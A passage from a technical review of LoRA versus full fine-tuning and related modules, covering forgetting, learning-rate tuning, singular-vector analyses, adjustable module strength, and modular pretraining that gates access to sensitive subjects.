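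Liu, Wang and Zhang also reproduced the older finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, when they kept only the learning rate that gave each method its best mathematics score. At lower rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA. Raising the rate improved mathematics scores relatively little and caused much more forgetting. They cite a concurrent paper by Rofin and colleagues that also found the learning rate important for forgetting.

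Their results were even clearer for a small GPT-2 model, which they pretrained on web text themselves so they could measure forgetting as the rise in loss on similar text. For every LoRA model, whatever its rank or learning rate, they found a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Larger ranks generally gave LoRA a better trade-off between learning and forgetting, the opposite of what we would expect if tightly limiting the update protected the model.

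Biderman and colleagues' learning-rate search may explain this. With full fine-tuning, two learning rates besides the best one reached at least 90% of the best score on code, and three did on mathematics. With LoRA, no other rate did. Full fine-tuning therefore gave developers more freedom than LoRA to change the learning rate without losing much of the new skill.

### How far the challenge reaches

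The challenge is strongest for mathematics, where the case for LoRA was already weakest because Biderman and colleagues' trade-off curves favoured full fine-tuning on MetaMathQA. LoRA's large advantage was on programming instructions, but Liu, Wang and Zhang list LoRA learning rates only for the mathematics data. These experiments don't show that a lower learning rate would remove the 18.5-point gap on code.

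A lower learning rate might reduce forgetting in full fine-tuning. In Biderman and colleagues' search, the best learning rate for full fine-tuning was 0.00005 on code and 0.00001 on mathematics. This fivefold difference may help explain why full fine-tuning forgot so much more on code. Repeating the programming experiment with several learning rates for each method would test this.

The result also depends on the optimiser, the rule that uses gradients to update the weights. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that full fine-tuning forgets least when it uses the same optimiser as pretraining, or a close relative. For Llama 2 that was AdamW, long the standard choice. Some recent leading models were pretrained with Muon instead, so fully fine-tuning them with AdamW is unlikely to give the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. Plain gradient descent did worst, causing much more forgetting for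 the same amount of learning.

If a developer chooses the learning rate only by the score on the new task, the model is likely to forget less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. A developer who also tests old abilities, and has enough memory, can choose a gentler full fine-tuning run. On the mathematics data, full fine-tuning then does as well as LoRA or better, but the best choice for code remains uncertain.

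### Why a smaller change can give a better trade-off

A simplified theory in the same paper explains why lowering the learning rate can help so much. Pretraining ends near a minimum of the pretraining loss, where the slope is close to zero. A small change in the weights therefore has almost no effect in proportion to its size, and the rise in loss depends mainly on its square. For one weight matrix, Liu, Wang and Zhang approximate forgetting as

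½ E‖ΔWx‖²

Here ΔW is the total change to the matrix, x is an input the matrix receives when the model reads pretraining text, ‖ΔWx‖² is the squared size of the resulting change in the matrix's output, and E is the average over such inputs. The new task's loss is not at a minimum, so it falls roughly in proportion to ΔW. Halving a small change halves the learning but cuts the forgetting to a quarter. If the full change gives 10 units of learning and 4 of forgetting, half the change gives 5 units of learning and 1 of forgetting.

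As in the one-weight model, storing the change in a module instead of the base weights doesn't itself affect forgetting. Freezing the base can reduce forgetting only by leading training to a different ΔW that is smaller or affects old inputs less. A low-rank limit could also increase forgetting if it excludes the directions that would teach the task with the least disturbance. Liu, Wang and Zhang's theory predicts that LoRA generally can't reach the best trade-off between learning and forgetting, but it assumes small changes and several idealised properties of the network.

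LoRA may cause little forgetting when its change to the model is small, and much more once the change passes a threshold. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard found signs of this threshold in a toy model of attention in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (2024). They also found a threshold in the number of layers. They report similar trends in real models, but their theory covers only the toy model.

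### Comparisons at equal learning

Other researchers have compared models that had learned the new task equally well, with mixed results. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that, on every task, LoRA lost less of its ability to predict pretraining text than full fine-tuning did. This is good evidence that LoRA doesn't forget less only because it learns less. But in a test of several learning rates on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at the high rates. The paper links this to changes that high rates cause in the structure of the weight matrices.

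Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, found almost no difference in forgetting between full fine-tuning and LoRA. They gave Qwen2.5 1.5B four sets of multiple-choice questions, trained it on the ones it got wrong and then retested it on the ones it had got right. Full fine-tuning taught it 549 new answers, and a rank-16 LoRA on the attention layers taught it 551. Of the 3,215 questions it had answered correctly before training, it got 703 wrong after full fine-tuning and 705 after LoRA. LoRA did a little better on two of the sets and a little worse on the other two.

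That comparison is a poor guide to normal practice because both methods used plain gradient descent. When Yang, Zhan and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning with Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, the model learned 1,937 of the 1,978 questions instead of 549 and forgot 695 instead of 703. Adam therefore gave full fine-tuning a much better trade-off between learning and forgetting, at least on the training questions, and it might have improved LoRA by a larger or smaller amount. The experiment does show that severe forgetting can occur with a frozen base and a low rank, since the LoRA model lost more than a fifth of its correct answers.

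*Least but not Last* (2026) reports that, in the same set of experiments, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning on one dataset and less on another. On the first, LoRA's forgetting was 6.62 against 5.30 for full fine-tuning, with almost the same accuracy (92.95% and 92.93%). On the second, LoRA's forgetting was 0.43 against 2.69, and it was also more accurate (90.08% against 87.58%). Because results vary this much by task, an average over a few datasets can favour either method, depending on which datasets the researcher includes.

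### Ways to reduce forgetting

Lowering the learning rate and stopping earlier require nothing extra, so more elaborate remedies should be compared with them. One such remedy is to initialize LoRA's two matrices from selected components of the frozen weight matrix instead of from random values and zeros. In *Least but not Last*, starting from components of intermediate size gave 93.74% accuracy and forgetting of 2.15 on the first dataset, better on both measures than plain LoRA and full fine-tuning.

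LaLoRA (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*) instead adds a penalty to LoRA's training. The researchers first estimate how much each LoRA parameter matters to the model's existing abilities. The original pretraining data is usually unavailable, so they run the untrained LoRA on a few examples that stand in for those abilities. For each parameter, they square the gradient of the log probability of the correct answer on each example and add up the squares. A large total means that even a small change to that parameter would affect the model's answers on these examples.

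Training on the new task then minimises

task loss + λ Σ Dᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ is a parameter's current value, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value and Dᵢ is its estimated importance. Suppose one parameter has an importance of 100 and another has an importance of 1. Moving the first by 0.1 adds 1 × λ to the loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.01 × λ. Training is therefore free to use the unimportant parameters and has to justify any change to the important ones. Raising λ protects more of the old ability and slows learning of the new task.

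On a Llama model trained for mathematics, LaLoRA achieved a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than methods that use the model's activations or the structure of its weights to choose what to protect. Sliwa and colleagues also found that it worked with very little stand-in data. One limitation is that the simplest version of the formula gives A an importance of zero, because B starts at zero, so the entire penalty falls on B. Once B moves away from zero, changes to A affect old answers, but the estimate made before training can't account for this.

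LaLoRA adapts an older method, elastic weight consolidation, which applies the same kind of penalty to all of a model's weights. The older method had mixed results in the full fine-tuning experiments described above. In Pandey's experiments, its best setting reduced forgetting only to 15.5%, although the model's final accuracy of 67.0% was higher than with ordinary full fine-tuning or LoRA. In Yang, Zhan and colleagues' experiments, it more than halved forgetting on common-sense questions but nearly doubled forgetting on school science questions.

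Yang, Zhan and colleagues propose freezing weights selectively. Their method compares the gradient for the new questions with the gradient for questions the model already answers correctly. It updates a weight only if the change should improve performance on both sets, which typically leaves half to three-quarters of the weights frozen. The model forgot none of the known questions when the method had access to all of them during training, but this is close to training on the test set. On known questions held back from the method, the model forgot 10.9% of its correct MMLU answers, compared with 26.0% under ordinary full fine-tuning and 14.4% when the researchers simply mixed old questions into the training data.

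## Where does forgetting come from, and which modules forget least?

Two models can learn a task equally well but forget different amounts, so researchers have looked for the weight changes that cause forgetting. They have traced much of it to changes along the strongest directions of the weight matrices, although undoing those changes sometimes destroys the new skill too. In the most carefully tuned comparison of modules so far, plain LoRA usually forgot least.

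### Singular values and vectors

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into components. Each component takes the input's length along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and produces the result along an output direction. The input and output directions are called singular vectors. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

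The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1 and its singular vectors lie along the two axes. If a rank-1 LoRA adds 2 to every entry, the rows become (5, 2) and (2, 3). The largest singular value rises to about 6.2, and its singular vector turns from (1, 0) to about (0.85, 0.53). The input (1, 0) now produces (5, 2) instead of (3, 0).

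Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In two dimensions, a new direction can't be very different from both original ones, because even the diagonal has a similarity of 0.71 with each axis. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector's similarity to every original direction can be as low as 1/64, or about 0.016, so a module can add a direction that resembles none of them.

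### Intruder dimensions

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (NeurIPS 2025) calls these additions intruder dimensions. The researchers compared the ten strongest directions in each trained matrix with all the directions in the original. They counted a direction as an intruder if its similarity to every original direction fell below a threshold.

They found intruders in Biderman and colleagues' Llama-2-7B models at LoRA ranks up to 256, but almost none in fully fine-tuned models. A rank-2,048 LoRA trained on mathematics had none, which suggests that low rank is part of the cause. LoRA's multiplication of two trained matrices also seems to contribute, because freezing one matrix (A) and training only the other (B) sharply reduced the number of intruders in RoBERTa.

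Models with more intruders forgot more. Across RoBERTa runs at several learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text was 0.97, where 1 means an identical ranking. For Llama-2-7B it was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task for either model.

A high learning rate could produce both intruders and forgetting without one causing the other. To test for a causal link, the researchers shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix after training:

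new matrix = trained matrix − (1 − λ)σuvᵀ

Here σ is the intruder's singular value, and u and v are its output and input directions. Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder. The table gives percentage changes for Llama-2-7B, with forgetting measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text.

| Training data and LoRA rank | Task accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Task accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
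|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Mathematics, 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| Mathematics, 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Programming, 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Programming, 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |
| Programming, 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

Shrinking the intruders mildly reduced accuracy little in every case. Stronger shrinking removed a third of the forgetting in the rank-256 mathematics model with almost no loss of accuracy, but the rank-16 model lost 15% of its accuracy. Shrinking an original direction of similar strength instead increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting.

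It's less clear that intruders are worse than the rest of the LoRA update. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *PEFT-Arena* that shrinking a whole update also tends to recover general ability while keeping much of the new skill. A stricter control would be to shrink the whole LoRA update until it lost the same amount of accuracy, then compare the forgetting. Intruders also can't explain forgetting in general, since full fine-tuning causes plenty of it without them.

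Intruders build up when a developer trains a model repeatedly. The researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA into the weights before starting the next. Every task added intruders, and the LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model did. Pandey found the opposite with BERT, but Pandey's LoRA had probably learned very little, whereas LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task in the RoBERTa experiment. Keeping a separate module for each task would avoid the build-up.

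The lowest ranks did worst in that experiment, though this may not be due to rank. The paper's standard recipe set α to twice the rank and held the product of α and the learning rate constant, so a rank-1 LoRA trained at 64 times the learning rate of a rank-64 one. In the paper's results, higher learning rates produced more intruders.

### Six modules with tuned learning rates

Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared six modules on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* They gave the modules roughly equal numbers of trained parameters and trained each on 20,000 examples of mathematics or programming. For each module, they tried five learning rates, chose one using held-out data, and trained with three random seeds. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on 200 Wikipedia articles.

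The table describes the modules and gives their results after programming training on Llama. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short programming problems. The base model scored 31.7% on HumanEval+ and 50.8% on MBPP+. Forgetting is measured in thousandths of a nat per token.

| Module | How it changes a weight matrix | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Adds the product of two thin matrices | 37.0% | 54.8% | 10.73 |
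| DoRA | Trains the length of each row separately and uses a LoRA to change its direction | 37.8% | 56.1% | 13.51 |
| HRA | Multiplies the matrix by a series of trained reflections | 35.6% | 55.6% | 15.09 |
| MiLoRA | Starts LoRA's two matrices from the weakest singular components and trains those | 37.8% | 54.1% | 22.61 |
| OFT | Multiplies the matrix by trained rotations | 39.0% | 54.4% | 25.01 |
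| PiSSA | Starts LoRA's two matrices from the strongest singular components and trains those | 40.4% | 53.9% | 43.00 |

PiSSA forgot four times as much as LoRA. It had the best score on one programming test and the worst on the other, so it's unclear whether it learned more in exchange. Both methods forgot little in absolute terms. PiSSA's rise of 43 thousandths lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 4%, and LoRA's rise of 10.73 thousandths lowers it by about 1%. On Qwen, forgetting ranged from 1.60 for LoRA to 4.25 for PiSSA, but the training hardly improved Qwen's programming.

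PiSSA and MiLoRA train some components of the original matrix and freeze only the rest, so removing the trained part alone wouldn't restore the original model. A developer can fix this by converting the total change into an ordinary LoRA of twice the rank.

After mathematics training at the largest module size, all six modules scored within two points of each other on each model. LoRA forgot least in four of the six combinations of model and size. One of the exceptions shows how strongly forgetting depends on the learning rate. On Qwen, held-out accuracy was highest at a rate of 0.001 for the rank-7 LoRA and 0.00001 for the rank-14 LoRA. Their test scores were almost identical, at 83.1% and 83.2%, but the rank-7 LoRA forgot 23.7 thousandths of a nat and the rank-14 LoRA forgot 2.0.

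When Li and colleagues compared all six modules at the same learning rate and size, PiSSA forgot most in all 39 complete comparisons on the language models, so the learning rate doesn't explain its poor retention. DoRA beat LoRA's average score on every programming test but usually forgot slightly more. The experiment included no full fine-tuning, so it can only rank the modules against one another.

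### Putting the original directions back

OFT's rotations leave a matrix's singular values unchanged, which is why its designers expected rotations to protect pretrained knowledge. LoRA hardly changes the singular values either, because small changes to a big matrix mostly rotate its singular vectors. In the largest LoRAs on Llama, the change in singular values was only 3% to 4% as large as the change in the weights. Li and colleagues calculate that this ratio is typically 1/√4096, or 1.6%, for a random small change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

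Resetting every singular value to its original size while keeping the trained directions changed accuracy on mathematics by no more than 1.3 points in any of 108 models. Almost all of the new skill is therefore in the directions. OFT's guarantee covers the singular values, which barely change and matter little to the task.

In a second experiment, the researchers sorted each matrix's components by their original strength and divided them into three groups of roughly equal size. They then restored the original directions in one group and left the other two as trained. Restoring the strongest group reduced forgetting in all 108 models, and in 106 of them it reduced forgetting more than restoring either of the other groups did.

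The effect on the new skill was much less consistent. These are the results of restoring the strongest group in the largest modules, with forgetting again in thousandths of a nat and accuracy in percentage points on mathematics problems:

| Module | Llama: forgetting before | Llama: forgetting removed | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 49 | 25 | −27.4 | −1.0 |
| DoRA | 51 | 23 | −27.0 | −0.2 |
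| OFT | 37 | 34 | −19.0 | +1.0 |
| MiLoRA | 94 | 49 | −5.8 | 0.0 |
| PiSSA | 65 | 63 | −71.2 | −87.3 |
| HRA | 99 | 89 | −11.1 | −77.6 |

PiSSA trains the strongest components, so restoring them removes nearly everything it learned. On Llama, its accuracy fell to zero. For LoRA on Qwen, the operation appears to succeed only at rank 28. It lowered the score by 49.7 points at rank 14 and by 82.0 at rank 7. Some of these losses may come from combining old and new directions that were never used together during training, rather than from removing what the model had learned.

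In both this experiment and the one on intruders, much of the forgetting came from the strongest directions. Shrinking one intruder per matrix is a much smaller change than replacing a third of the components, which may be why it usually reduced accuracy less. Developers would still need to retest the model on the new task after either repair.

### A different winner in PEFT-Arena

Huang and colleagues concluded that OFT offers the best trade-off between learning and retention. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and a small Llama model on mathematics or medicine, and measured retention by the average score on three tests: IFEval, a set of factual questions and a set of reasoning problems. These are some of the changes, in percentage points, after mathematics training on Qwen:

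| Method | Trained parameters | Mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | +15.3 | −12.7 |
| OFT | 17.6 million | +11.6 | −2.6 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +7.2 | −7.8 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +9.2 | −22.2 |
| IA3 | 1.8 million | −0.2 | −2.3 |

PEFT-Arena trained every module at the same learning rate, 0.0002, and each result comes from a single run, so OFT's lead over LoRA may be less decisive than it looks. Li and colleagues found that the best rates for their six modules on mathematics ranged from 0.00001 to 0.001. For PiSSA on Qwen, the best rate was 0.00003, about a seventh of PEFT-Arena's. On the small Llama model, PiSSA's mathematics score fell from 27.8% to 0.7%, which looks like failed training.

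OFT's results were also erratic. A version with twice as many parameters lost 11.0 points of general ability instead of 2.6, close to the 12.1 points that a LoRA of similar size lost. Three of the study's seven researchers helped invent OFT, which is another reason for an independent replication with tuned learning rates. Li and colleagues' experiments come close to that, and OFT had no consistent advantage in them. In both studies, PiSSA tended to forget a lot.

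Part of the measured loss may come from the form of the answers. The training examples allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, but the general tests gave the model a context of only 1,024, so a model that had learned to reason at length might run out of room before answering. Additional tests on the Llama model also suggest this. After mathematics training, full fine-tuning scored 12.7% on WinoGrande and LoRA scored 12.2%, far below the 50% or so that a model would get by guessing between the two options in each question.

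The kind of training made a larger difference than the choice of module. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen on mathematics by reinforcement learning, its general ability rose by 1.3 to 1.9 points with full fine-tuning, LoRA and OFT, while its mathematics improved by 11.6 to 12.6 points. The learning rates were also much lower, at a twentieth of the earlier rate for the modules, so the training signal may not be the only cause.

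The team also looked for signs of forgetting in the hidden states. They ran the base and trained models on the same general questions, rotated one set of hidden states to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the remaining difference. This difference measures how much training changed the relations among inputs, ignoring any rotation they all share. Across 20 trained models, it correlated with forgetting at 0.71. The rank correlation was only 0.57, so a few extreme cases, probably including PiSSA, strengthen the first figure.

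### How far to trust published rankings

Single runs and untuned learning rates are common in this field. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduced methods in Hugging Face's software library for small modules, a different set from the 64 studies that Lee and colleagues examined. They checked whether each paper documented basic precautions in at least one of its main comparisons between the new method and an older one:

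| Precaution | Papers that documented it |
|---|---|
| Repeated training runs of both methods, with the resulting uncertainty | 9 of 64 |
| A learning rate chosen for each method from at least three, using separate data | 7 of 64 |
| The candidate learning rates for both methods | 13 of 64 |
| Comparable models, data, training time, modified matrices and module sizes | 25 of 64 |

No comparison met all four conditions, though some papers may have taken steps that the reviewers couldn't confirm. For repeated runs, the reviewers found clear evidence that five papers didn't meet the condition and couldn't tell for 50. They also relied partly on AI systems to read the papers, which could have introduced errors.

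Even so, a new module's lead of a point or so over LoRA is weak evidence that it's better. In Li and colleagues' results for the smallest modules on Llama, OFT led LoRA on mathematics by 0.6 points, but the standard deviation between seeds was 1.5 points for OFT and 1.1 for LoRA. A single run of each could easily have reversed the order. The gap in forgetting between LoRA and PiSSA after programming training is much more reliable, at 0.032 nats with standard deviations below 0.001.

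### What is known about ReFT

Neither comparison includes ReFT. The closest module in PEFT-Arena is IA3, which rescales numbers inside the model as it runs. IA3 kept most of Qwen's general ability after mathematics training but learned no mathematics, so its result is weak evidence of how well hidden-state edits preserve general ability when they do learn.

Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning*, applied LoReFT's formula to image classifiers that learned new classes in stages. They trained the edits only on the first group of classes, then froze those edits. For each later class, the system averaged the hidden states of its example images and used the average to recognise new images of that class. Later stages therefore couldn't overwrite the edits, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a ReFT module is trained repeatedly.

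Luo and colleagues tested whether learning the first classes damages the model's ability to recognise others. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects, the untouched model ended with 53.6% accuracy over all classes. Full fine-tuning on the first group lowered this to 48.3%, while the LoReFT edits raised it to 58.6% and a bottleneck adapter raised it to 55.2%. But on ImageNet-A, a harder set, the LoReFT edits finished at 49.1%, slightly below the untouched model's 49.4%. The researchers report one initial learning rate, 0.05, and don't describe tuning it for each method, which may be why full fine-tuning did badly. They didn't test LoRA.

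They also argue that LoReFT limits how far hidden states can drift, because the rows of R are orthonormal. This ensures that the edit is no longer than Wh + b − Rh. But training can make W and b arbitrarily large, so this puts no fixed limit on the drift.

For language models, Kishore's low MMLU score with a hidden-state module is only weak evidence that such modules cause forgetting. A LoReFT module for instruction following might cause less forgetting, since it edits so few tokens and layers, but its edits still influence the whole answer. The loss measured on a Wikipedia article would depend on where the researcher chose to apply the edits, because the article has no prompt for them to act on. Asking the model questions as ordinary prompts, before and after training, would be a fairer test.

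## Can the trained behaviour be turned up, down or off afterwards?

A developer can turn a module off completely and can usually weaken it smoothly. Strengthening it beyond the level used in training, or adding several modules together, is much less reliable. A fully fine-tuned model has the same controls if the developer has kept the base weights. The practical advantage of a small module is that different users of one running model can have different settings.

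### Four kinds of control

In the table, W₀ is a frozen weight matrix, ΔW is the complete change a LoRA makes to it, h is a hidden state and f(h) is the change a module makes to that state. α is the steering strength, written as λ, γ or t in some papers.

| Control | LoRA | Hidden-state edit |
|---|---|---|
| Detach | W₀ | h |
| Scale | W₀ + αΔW | h + αf(h) |
| Combine or subtract | W₀ + α₁ΔW₁ + α₂ΔW₂ | h + α₁f₁(h) + α₂f₂(h) |
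| Apply selectively | W₀ + g·αΔW | h + g·αf(h) |

Subtracting a module means giving it a negative strength. The gate g is 1 for the inputs or tokens the module should affect, 0 for the others, or a fraction for partial use.

For a LoRA, these formulas are exact within one matrix. The output for an input x is W₀x + αΔWx, so halving α halves the module's contribution. To combine two LoRAs exactly, a developer has to add their products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Adding the thin matrices before multiplying gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which contains the unwanted terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁.

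Changing a module's strength scales its effect on behaviour only approximately, because later steps in the model are nonlinear. In the one-weight model, with its base weight of 2 and added weight of 3, suppose the next step passes on only the amount by which a value exceeds 4. For an input of 1, the base model produces 2, so the next step passes on nothing. The full module raises the value to 5, so the step passes on 1. At half strength the value is 3.5, and the module has no effect. At double strength the value is 8, and the step passes on 4, four times as much as at full strength. The effects of separate modules also don't always add up. Two modules that each add 1.5 to the weight have no effect separately, but together they make the step pass on 1.

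The order of hidden-state edits can also matter. If two LoReFT edits act on the same direction one after the other, the second overwrites the first. Raising the strength of such an edit above full strength makes it overshoot its target. For example, an edit that moves a value from 10 to 4 at full strength moves it to −2 at double strength.

### Half strength and triple strength

Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, tested how a module behaves between these settings. They trained low-rank hidden-state edits on programming data, with Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct as the frozen model, and varied the strength of the edits after training. They then measured perplexity (e raised to the loss in nats, so lower is better) on similar data.

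| Strength | Edits at six layers | Edit at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (module off) | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| 1 (as trained) | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 219.37 | 5.51 |

At half strength, the six-layer module gave 86% of its full improvement in loss. At double strength, it made the model worse at predicting code than it was without the module. Amplification did much less harm to the single-layer module, which suggests that the overshoot builds up from layer to layer, though Ekin and colleagues don't have a full explanation. They also don't claim that a half-strength module produces useful behaviour of its own, since perplexity measures only how well the model predicts text.

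An unmerged LoRA also offers this control, although their paper describes it as something that changes to the weights can't offer. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026), for example, tests trained LoRAs at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0 without retraining them.

Choosing the strength separately for each LoRA may bring little benefit over a sensible fixed value. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) chose among five strengths for each of 24 trained LoRAs, using separate calibration data. The rule picked the largest strength for which the estimated risk of regression was within 10% at that strength and at every smaller one. It chose full strength for 17 LoRAs, 0.75 for six and 0.5 for one. The selected models scored 8 points higher on average than the models before training, but only 0.38 points higher than with a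 fixed strength of 0.75, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule reduced regressions but did not guarantee that they stayed below the limit.

### The same dial in a fully fine-tuned model

Ostermann and colleagues describe full fine-tuning as hard to reverse, but a developer who has kept the base weights can subtract them from the tuned weights W and apply any fraction of the difference:

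W₀ + α(W − W₀)

This is the same formula used to scale a LoRA, except that ΔW can have any rank. In *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied it to 18 released models, from Llama-3.2 1B to Mixtral 8x22B, and called it partial adaptation. Here ΔW includes the effects of everything the makers did after pretraining, often reinforcement learning as well as instruction tuning.

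They tried nine strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of an eighth. At each one they tested the model on 21 standard language tasks, such as classifying a text or extracting an answer from it, with a few worked examples in the prompt. This is called few-shot prompting, and base models can do it too. They measured instruction following with AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an earlier GPT-4 as the opponent and corrects for length. These are five of the models:

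| Model | Few-shot score: base | Fully tuned | Best mixture | Best strength | Change in AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.64 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.81 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −9.95 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 0.75 | −1.57 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.93 |

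All 18 models had their best few-shot score below full strength, and 17 did better at an intermediate strength than at either end. İrsoy and colleagues picked the best of nine settings on the same tasks they report, so some of the smaller gains are probably due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why 17 of the 18 models peaked between 0.25 and 0.75.

Weaker instruction tuning lowered the AlpacaEval win rate in every model compared, but the few-shot gain can be larger than this loss. Llama-2 70B at a strength of 0.625 scored 5.9% higher on the few-shot tasks than when fully tuned, while its win rate fell by at most 1%. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes models wordy, which hurts on tasks that require a short, exact answer. Some of the few-shot gain may therefore come from the form of the answers rather than from recovered knowledge.

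### Different settings for different users

Full fine-tuning does not produce a compact weight update (ΔW), so a provider serving two users at different strengths would have to keep two complete sets of weights in memory or rebuild the model between requests. With an unmerged LoRA, the server can multiply the module's contribution by a number stored for each user. A provider could then turn up a safety module for a single suspicious session, as *Constitutional adapters* (2026) proposes.

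The choice can even change from one token to the next. Ekin and colleagues put seven sets of hidden-state edits on one frozen model: two for code and one each for general instructions, mathematics, medicine, summaries and preferred answers. A small router with about 11,000 parameters reads a hidden state and gives each set a share of the influence on that token. The state then becomes

h + g₁(h)f₁(h) + … + g₇(h)f₇(h)

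where the shares g₁ to g₇ add up to one. The seven sets took 33 MB, and the whole system took 3.12 GB of memory, compared with 21.6 GB for seven copies of the model.

Blending raised perplexity on the second code set from 2.21 with its own module alone to 2.54 with the router, or 0.14 nats per token, the largest proportional rise among the seven sets. On this set's tokens, the router gave the set's own module only 56% of the influence, and most of the rest went to the module for the other code set. For mathematics and medicine, the right module got at least 94% of the influence, and perplexity hardly changed. These tests measured prediction and preference between ready-made answers, so they don't show how well the blended model writes.

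### Turning a subject on and off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to dangerous knowledge. The goal was a single model whose knowledge of virology, for example, would be available only to people with permission. The method, GRAM, adds a small feed-forward module for each sensitive subject during pretraining. Text on a subject always updates its module but updates the shared weights only part of the time, so the base is not frozen. For comparison, the team also pretrained a model without the sensitive subjects, froze it and trained one LoRA per subject.

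The models had 800 million parameters and a module for each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in an uncommon programming language. The researchers raised the strength of one module from 0 to 1 with the other three switched off. They measured the result as a compute ratio, the share of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as one trained normally on all the data.

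As the strength rose, the ratio for the chosen subject climbed steadily, reaching about 0.98 for GRAM's virology module and 0.95 for the virology LoRA. The ratio for general text stayed at about 1 throughout for both kinds of module. The trained behaviour could therefore be adjusted smoothly with almost no side effect. Freezing may not fully explain the LoRA result, however, because the team trained each LoRA on equal amounts of general and specialist text, which also trained it to leave general predictions unchanged.

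Switching off one of these modules also removes more than switching off an ordinary instruction-tuning module, because the base model for these LoRAs never saw the sensitive text. An ordinary base model already has the knowledge that its module draws on. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues tried to restore excluded topics by training on 128 samples from each. The compute ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.77 with the LoRAs off, from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM's modules off, and from 0.78 to 0.87 for models trained without the topics. For a model trained on everything and then made to unlearn the topics, it rose from 0.84 to 0.98, an almost complete recovery.

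The protection depends on labelling the sensitive text. When half the labels were missing, the LoRAs' base model trained on the unlabelled specialist text and had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the excluded subjects. GRAM's ratio was 0.60, even though it trained on the same text. The researchers think that once a module has specialised, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text, but they haven't tested this directly.

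GRAM's modules also combined better than the LoRAs. GRAM's virology performance stayed high with all four of its modules on, but adding all four LoRAs together made the model worse in every category, including general text. Each LoRA had trained alone, so none was trained on inputs that the others had changed. GRAM was partly prepared for combining modules, because a random module was switched on for a fifth of its general-text training batches. But it never trained with all four on, and Roland and colleagues don't know why its modules combine better. They also measured only loss and don't know whether later instruction tuning would strengthen or weaken the separation.

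### How well hidden-state edits steer

Steering vectors and related edits have an adjustable strength, which could make them useful for control. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to make an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated requests. The methods that needed training had up to 144 examples per concept.

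An AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the request (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and one that scores zero on any of the three gets zero. An answer that talks only about the bridge and ignores the request therefore gets zero.

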